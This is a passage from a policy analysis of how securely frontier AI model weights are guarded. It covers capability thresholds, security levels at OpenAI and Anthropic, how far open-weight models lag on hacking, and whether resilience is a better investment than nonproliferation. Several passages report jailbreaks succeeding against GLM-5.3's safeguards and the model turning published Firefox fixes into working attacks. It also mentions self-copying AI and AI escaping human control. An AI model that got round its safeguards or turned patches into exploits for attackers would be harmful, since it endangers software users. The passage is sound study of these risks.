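Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. At the rental price used earlier, $3 per chip per hour, and an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second per chip, $500,000 buys about 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. The small biology model in the earlier comparison would therefore use about a fortieth of the European threshold and less than a four-hundredth of the Californian one. The EU can designate a model below its threshold, but only after someone has noticed it.

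General models will also fall below a fixed compute threshold as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as the estimate cited earlier suggests it did until 2023, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

### Deciding when a model has crossed a threshold

Capability thresholds avoid these errors only if someone can tell when a model has crossed one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard this is. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The second test requires twice the normal rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If effective computing power (the combined effect of more chips and better methods) normally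 grows ninefold in a year, the doubled rate is

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet this demanding standard. To apply it, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and how much of the difference came from automation rather than extra staff or chips. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. By then it had decided that AI assistance would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without that help.

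Anthropic gave METR private data to check the company's conclusions about the models it had in mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that judgment uncertain.

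As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other the company's direction. But the date matters for protecting weights. If METR's suspicion is right, a model needed stronger security about four months before the company decided that it did. If the yearly chance of theft is 10%, the chance over four months is about 3.5%.

A strength of the November decision was that it acted on expectations, because waiting until a model has proved dangerous delays security. The decision triggered a recommendation of roughly SL4 security for the weights, but its effect on them was limited because the company's own plan still did not require that level.

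### Stealing a model before anyone has tested it

A thief can steal a model's weights during training or on the day training ends, but most tests for dangerous capabilities come later, when the developer is preparing a release. The weights need protection from the moment a dangerous capability appears, which may be before anyone has detected it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to solve this with a safety buffer. The company would test a model each time its effective computing power had grown fourfold, using tests cautious enough to show that a model with six times as much would still be below the threshold. A model that passed would stay within the tested range until the next check, with some margin. Anthropic found that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. In October 2024, it admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer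 and that some others had omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The new policy replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts.

OpenAI's framework has a related gap. At the High level, it requires adequate safeguards only before deployment, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development. Waiting until deployment works for preventing misuse by customers, who can't use a model before its release, but works less well for preventing theft, since an unreleased model is just as useful to a thief. The European Code covers the whole life of a model, and Anthropic's proposed law would cover the whole development environment, which is the better rule for weights.

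A developer can also avoid the problem by securing a new model for the most dangerous capability it might plausibly have, then relaxing the protection if tests don't find that capability. This is more burdensome, because some harmless models will spend weeks under strict controls. But it protects against weight theft better than testing first, because the developer can't recover weights stolen before the tests are finished.

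### Security that takes longer to build than models

New models arrive every few months, but the strongest protections take years to put in place. Developers can quickly add an approval step to a computer system, but they can't easily rebuild a data centre. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found top AI data centres were vulnerable to sabotage and model theft, and that sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably were too. Edouard Harris, one of the report's authors, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites they could not refit to the necessary standard.

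If security measures are required only on the day a model crosses a threshold, they will therefore come too late. If SL4 takes 24 months to build and a developer produces a new model every four months, the developer has to start building it six models ahead. Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025 and announced only 18 months later that it had met a threshold for which it recommends SL4. Karnofsky thinks even two years would be too short to stop state-backed thieves without something like a pause.

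Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the ambitious security research projects in its plan and set more detailed goals for them. This begins some of the slow work and is sensible for a developer that expects to need SL4, but a research project does not protect the current weights. Anthropic also describes such goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

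### Rules that a company can revise

Every company policy described here is voluntary, and the company that pays for the security can change the requirements. Anthropic's record of changes includes several that removed or weakened a requirement. In October 2024 it dropped a commitment to defend ASL-2 models against distillation, and turned a threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive independently into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It later narrowed the insider threats covered by the policy, and rewrote the policy in 2026.

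Many of these changes had good reasons. When Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy, it was guessing about models that did not exist, and some of its guesses were wrong. For example, it later concluded that the self-copying abilities it had first described did not justify ASL-3. Other revisions strengthened oversight. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The board must also approve every change to the policy, and the company publishes a record of the changes.

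If a company could not revise its security policy, it would have to keep spending money on threats that had turned out to be minor. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company dropped a requirement because it learned the threat was minor or because it wanted to avoid the expense. Timing is weak evidence, since a requirement dropped years before any model would trigger it is less suspicious than one dropped eight days before a release. SB 53 gives the public some protection by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not let anyone reject the change.

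Legislation could set the level of security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for a federal law in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slowing progress at the frontier. He did not make the level of security a separate principle, but evaluators with the same access as employees could at least settle disputes like the one between Habryka and Clinton.

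### Security at the end of 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. According to Faisal's account of the article, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same placement, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

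Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism, because outside reviewers can miss weaknesses as well as secret controls, so the true security level could be higher or lower. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI in September as part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in shows that skilled outsiders could get some way in, but it does not establish a security level either, because the researchers did not reach any weights.

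However, Anthropic's own documents support much of the finding. SL3 covers insiders with real access, whom ASL-3 has excluded since May 2025, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Faisal reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of unknown software flaws. The company also conceded there that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough, and said that no frontier developer met that bar.

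In the August report, Anthropic is more candid about its security than most companies are, but self-assessment has limits. The Next Web notes that in the same report Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The earlier rating did not account for the contractor platforms where the biology filters were off. Anthropic had left them out because it had not thought of them as a place where the risk could arise, not because anyone had lied. An outside reviewer who saw only the company's documents might also have missed them.

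| Level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SL3 | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly at or just below it |
| SL4 | Anthropic's recommendation for automated research, a threshold it says it has met |
| SL5 | Impossible in RAND's 2024 judgment; the SL5 Task Force aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029 |

Security near SL3 may be enough to stop gangs and terrorist groups from stealing models that pose the known biological danger ASL-3 addresses, though insiders remain the main gap. Security for models that can automate research falls short by at least one full level on RAND's scale, which means defending against attackers with ten times the people and money. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more about security and that governments should require it.

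Anthropic has begun to slow down, though its policy did not clearly require it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company announced the delay at the end of November to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. EconoTimes says the delay applies to the company's next large training run, and that staff must now wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research. Postponing training does more for weight security than postponing a release, because a trained model's weights can be stolen before it is released.

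## How much time secure weights buy, and whether to invest in resilience instead

Even if a developer prevented every theft, another company could still build an equally dangerous model and publish it. Premise 5 of the nonproliferation argument is that people who would misuse a stolen model could not soon get the same ability elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, a stolen model that could help with biological weapons added $2 billion of expected harm a year. The theft adds a total of $1 billion if an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later, and $10 billion if none appears for five years.

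Premise 6, that security can prevent or delay theft at an acceptable cost, depends on how much the time gained is worth. Critics of nonproliferation think governments would do better to invest in resilience, the ability of hospitals, networks and public health systems to withstand attacks regardless of which model the attackers use.

### Replication and distillation

A group that can't steal a model might train its own. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, and the first such model costs C to train, a group with a budget of B can afford to match it after

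t = log₄(C ÷ B) years.

Suppose the first model costs $1 billion. A company with $50 million could match it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after about five. Both would also need data and engineers. So a terrorist group is unlikely to reproduce a frontier model soon, but it doesn't need to if a richer developer publishes one.

Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. A gang without access to dozens of data-centre chips could wait for one of these smaller models.

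Distillation is faster than training from scratch, but it works best for a developer that already has a good model to improve. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

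A distilled model learns only from the hosted model's answers, so filters that block dangerous biology probably keep some of that knowledge out of the distilled model. The filters let programming answers through, and these contain much of what makes a model good at hacking. Distillation is therefore probably a better substitute for stealing the weights when the danger is a cyberattack than when it is a pathogen.

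Theft can also make distillation easier. A company with stolen weights could collect as many of the model's answers as it liked, with no filters and no risk of a ban, then use them to improve a model of its own and publish it. Weak security could therefore shorten the time until everyone else has similar capabilities.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Few violent groups could train or distil a capable model themselves, so their most important substitute for stolen weights is an open-weight model. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests and finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score.

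*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability, using an index designed to compare models over several years. On 3 December, the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

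Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so figures for the day of release understate the average. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. It peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*

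Open-weight models are somewhat further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

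In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate of the gap, based on an index that combines results from several hacking tests. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

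AISI and Epoch AI agree more closely than their figures suggest. AISI measured the lag up to the open-weight model's release, whereas Epoch AI measured it up to October, some weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public. Measuring to the release would cut Epoch AI's figure to about five months. The newest result shows a similar lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

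| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | Four months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Four months on short tasks, almost seven on a long attack |
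| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months (about five at release) |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About five months at release |

### Test scores and dangerous capability

A model can catch up on well-known tests while remaining far behind on work that matters to an attacker. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives the model 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, almost level with Mythos Preview's 92.9%. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

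Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers may tune their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Tests also go out of date, so a single fixed set can mislead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares models using the tests that defined the frontier in each period.

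General ability also doesn't reliably predict hacking ability. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at release. But it scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Developers can widen this difference deliberately. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and people who download it can try to train the ability back in.

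A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in danger. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, raising the chance of completing each step from 80% to 90% roughly tripled the chance of completing the whole attack. An open-weight model that is slightly less reliable than a stolen one could therefore be much less useful to a novice.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. AISI warns that its results allow no inference about abilities other than hacking. CAISI asked models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI was testing safeguards, so it did not grade whether the answers were correct. A developer that relies on the hacking figures could badly overestimate or underestimate how long its model's biological knowledge needs protecting.

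### The head start from an unreleased model

Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which a thief inside a company's network could take. The head start from a theft is the time until the developer releases the model plus the time until an open-weight model matches it. If a developer releases a model three months after training ends, and an open-weight model matches it four months later, someone who stole the weights on the day training ended would be seven months ahead of anyone relying on open-weight models.

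Longer safety testing, or a release limited to trusted customers, lengthens this head start. A developer holding back a dangerous model therefore has more need to guard its weights, though this is no reason to skip the testing. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography are an example.

The measured lags also cover only past models, but a thief's head start depends on how soon future open-weight models catch up. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.2 on 3 December would have kept an advantage until an open-weight model scored 368 on Raschka's index, and nobody knows when that will happen. In July, AISI said that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model from June, but neither model could complete AISI's hardest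 network.

### What a six-month delay averts

Suppose criminals could steal a model today, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months regardless. Security that prevents the theft delays their access to those capabilities by six months.

The value of the wait depends partly on how they attack. They might commit steady crime, such as ransomware, that does $500 million of extra damage a month for as long as they have the model. If defences never improve, the wait averts 6 × $500 million, or $3 billion. If defenders halve their remaining weaknesses every six months, the damage in month t is

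$500 million × (1/2)^(t/6).

Monthly damage would then fall from $500 million to $250 million during the wait, averaging about $360 million, so stopping the theft would avert about $2.2 billion in total.

Attackers might instead launch a single wave of attacks as soon as they get the model, after which their victims fix the flaws. If the wave would do $6 billion of damage today and defences stay the same, delaying the attackers by six months only postpones the damage. If defenders halve their weaknesses in that time, the wave does $3 billion of damage.

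| Kind of attack | Defences | Damage over two years if thieves get the model now | Damage if attackers wait six months | Damage averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady crime | No improvement | $12 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Steady crime | Weaknesses halve every six months | $4.1 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| One wave | No improvement | $6 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |
| One wave | Weaknesses halve every six months | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

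Better defences slightly reduce how much damage from steady crime the delay prevents, because there is less left to prevent. But the delay then prevents more than half of the two-year total, compared with a quarter if defences stay the same. Against a single wave of crime, the delay helps only if defenders use the extra time. The example assumes that defenders work equally fast whether or not the weights are stolen.

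A six-month delay would help less against a pathogen. If society took five years to halve its vulnerability to an epidemic, the delay would reduce the damage from a single attack by only about 7%. Governments could use the time better by choosing measures that work quickly, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

### Lasting denial, a buffer, or resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should permanently keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other rogue actors, not just delay their access. Weight security is one of the three measures it proposes. A lasting policy makes sense if the threat also lasts. A group that wants to kill millions may still want to in ten years, and one successful attack could be enough. But weight security alone can't keep dangerous AI from these groups permanently,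 because it doesn't cover models that other developers publish.

Toner thinks lasting denial would fail because it aims at a fixed level of capability. For policies aimed at the frontier, such as monitoring how fast AI is advancing, the government can track the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, is expensive to develop at first and then comes within reach of more people every year. The government would have to monitor more and more people, and would still miss some.

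Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples, which she describes as a non-expert's sketches, are helping utilities rework their security, developing broad-spectrum vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection.

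A longer buffer gives these projects more time. Toner suggests lengthening it by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they arrive, so that the projects can start sooner, and by making limited efforts to postpone wide availability. Preventing weight theft helps postpone wide availability, because a thief could otherwise end the buffer on the day a model is finished. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if several new threats arrive together, and she does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

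Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, go further in favour of resilience. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. If a new method suddenly made dangerous models cheap to train, a society that had relied on nonproliferation would have few other defences. They cite fuzzers, programs that search for software flaws at a scale no human could match. Fuzzers have been freely available for years and became mainly a tool for defenders, who have better access to the systems they test.

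Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but limited, because a fuzzer only finds a fault, and a skilled person usually has to turn it into an attack. Recent models can find the fault, turn it into an attack and carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

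They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the US government is bad at. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler. This is a good reason to fix the government, but it also partly supports those who want more time, because a slow government will take longer to build resilience.

### The buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

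The world had an adaptation buffer for hacking in 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a head start of about five months before attackers could get a comparable model, GLM-5.3. In the Anthropic team's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

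Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that losing this head start would have been a disaster. Earlier in October, he had argued that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He wrote that a public release of Mythos's weights in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk." A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" then followed. Lambert says he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

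The calm in September is weak evidence about what a theft in April would have done. By September, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, many of which would still have been open to attackers who stole the model in April. The October wave of disclosures is also inconclusive, since a disclosure often means that someone is repairing a flaw, not that anyone has exploited it.

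An experiment by Epoch AI suggests that defenders have not finished adapting. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Lambert points out that an attacker would still need to get people to visit a malicious website. But when a software maker takes weeks to deliver a published fix, attackers with a free model now have enough time to turn it into an attack.

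### Uranium, chips and weights

Kapoor and Narayanan think the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation fails in an important way, because AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium or plutonium. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has worked to some extent because a bomb requires one of these materials, which are hard to make and possible to track. In AI, they argue, the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months.

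Toner imagines what nuclear policy would look like if bombs worked more like AI and each year needed less uranium, enriched to a lower level. At first, inspectors could watch only a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Chips are a partial bottleneck. Training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A government can find a cluster large enough for training, but it can't realistically find every group of eight chips, and the thief in the earlier example needed only 32 to run a stolen model.

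A thief who takes the weights of a finished model avoids the need for a huge cluster, the one physical obstacle in AI development. This counts in favour of securing weights. While only a few copies exist, guarding them is more like guarding finished warheads than tracking uranium through the world's mines and factories, because the guards know where the copies are and nobody outside has to submit to inspection.

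Securing a model's weights limits the spread of its dangerous capabilities only until an equally capable model is free to download, which may happen as soon as next year. A country that secured its nuclear warheads in 1960, by contrast, was still keeping a rare weapon from terrorists decades later. For hacking, the benefit of securing a particular model could last only months. It may last longer for abilities that open-weight developers choose to leave out of their models.

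### Whether the argument also applies to open release

If the theft of a model would be dangerous enough to justify expensive security, it seems inconsistent to let a developer publish an equally dangerous one. Publication gives the same file to more people than theft does. In the invented figures used earlier, publication led to an additional mass-casualty attack 160 times as often as theft by a careful state. Open release by one company would also make the others' security spending nearly pointless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this reasoning and treat it as a warning. They say that to enforce nonproliferation fully, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even hosted access to capable ones. This might lead to licences, controls on publishing research and limits on the movement of researchers.

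They have a precedent in encryption. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to rely on encryption.

The opposite answer is that publishing weights benefits the public, while secret theft does not. An open-weight model lets people keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw. Let B be the value of these benefits and H the expected extra harm from making the weights available. Preventing theft is worthwhile whenever H exceeds the cost of security. Preventing publication is justified only if H also exceeds the sum of B, the loss of liberty and the cost of enforcement.

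Suppose releasing a model would cause $2 billion of expected harm and bring $5 billion of benefits. A company that has chosen to keep such a model closed should still protect it, because a theft would bring most of the harm and few of the benefits. But a government should not stop another company from publishing a similar model. If the expected harm were $50 billion, it would outweigh the benefits, and anyone who accepted the argument about theft would also have to oppose the release.

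Anyone who accepts the case for weight security must therefore judge open releases by their danger, but need not support a general ban. Some open-weight developers already do this to a degree. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Meanwhile, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks is very little time, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards remained weak. Moonshot's decision to reduce a dangerous ability and publish the rest is more promising, if the reduction lasts.

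Hosted access is easier to accept because the developer keeps control of the safeguards, so a person can favour both strong weight security and wide public access. They would have to restrict hosted access only if its safeguards failed so often that a customer could do nearly as much harm as someone who had stolen the weights.

### Costs to research, openness and competition

Supporters of weight security can reply to Kapoor and Narayanan that securing weights burdens thieves far more than users. The two call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, limits the liberty of people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Securing weights is precautionary, but it barely limits the public's liberty. Most customers would not notice whether a hosted model's weights were at SL2 or SL4. Legislators can also require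 security through an ordinary law.

The strictest security measures slow the work of the developer's own researchers. Some of those researchers work on safety, so security can delay research that makes models less dangerous.

Outside researchers may lose more. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Most of that loss comes from the developer's decision to keep the model closed, and better security for weights that were already secret adds little to it. But a developer at SL4 might also refuse to share the weights with outside evaluators it would once have trusted with a copy. It could avoid some of this harm by letting them work inside its secure facility, though that is slower and gives the developer more control over what they study.

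The cost of security also affects which companies can compete. If SL4 costs $500 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would take 2.5% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Requiring SL4 only for models with dangerous capabilities would spare small companies with harmless models this cost, but it would still leave the most powerful models to the few companies that can afford to secure them.

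Z.ai made a similar complaint when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted advanced cyber defence tools to be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model firms. The concern is reasonable, even though Z.ai sells a competing product. Anthropic, a private company, chose which of the world's defenders got the best tool first when it decided who could use Mythos Preview.

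Publishing dangerous weights would spread the power that AI companies hold, but it would also give that power to criminals. Giving more defenders hosted access would spread some of it without giving it to criminals. The companies could still change their prices, terms or models, so customers would also need competing suppliers or public rules.

### Dividing effort between security and resilience

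Resilience measures, such as a hospital patching its systems, reduce the risk from a dangerous model whether the attacker stole it, downloaded it or trained it. Weight security protects only against theft, and it loses most of its value once an equally capable open-weight model is released.

In the example of steady crime, suppose $100 million could buy either a security measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points or faster repairs, so that defenders halve their weaknesses every five months instead of every six. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months, stopping a theft averts about $2.2 billion in losses, so the security measure is worth about $220 million. Faster repairs would save about $450 million over the following 18 months, whether or not anyone steals the model, so resilience is the better investment in this case.

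The result reverses if no equally capable open-weight model appears during the two years. In that case, preventing the theft averts all $4.1 billion of damage, so the security measure is worth about $410 million. Faster repairs save about $580 million only if a theft happens, so at a 20% chance of theft they are worth about $120 million.

Weight security therefore deserves more of the effort for unreleased models and for dangers that open-weight models do not yet pose. Resilience deserves more of it for hacking abilities that will be free to download within six months, especially in places that are slow to install security patches.

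AI developers usually pay to guard their own weights, while software makers, hospitals and governments pay for most resilience work. If a developer spent less on security, the savings would not automatically go to resilience. The two efforts compete more directly for legislators' attention and for security specialists, who could help secure either a data centre or a hospital.
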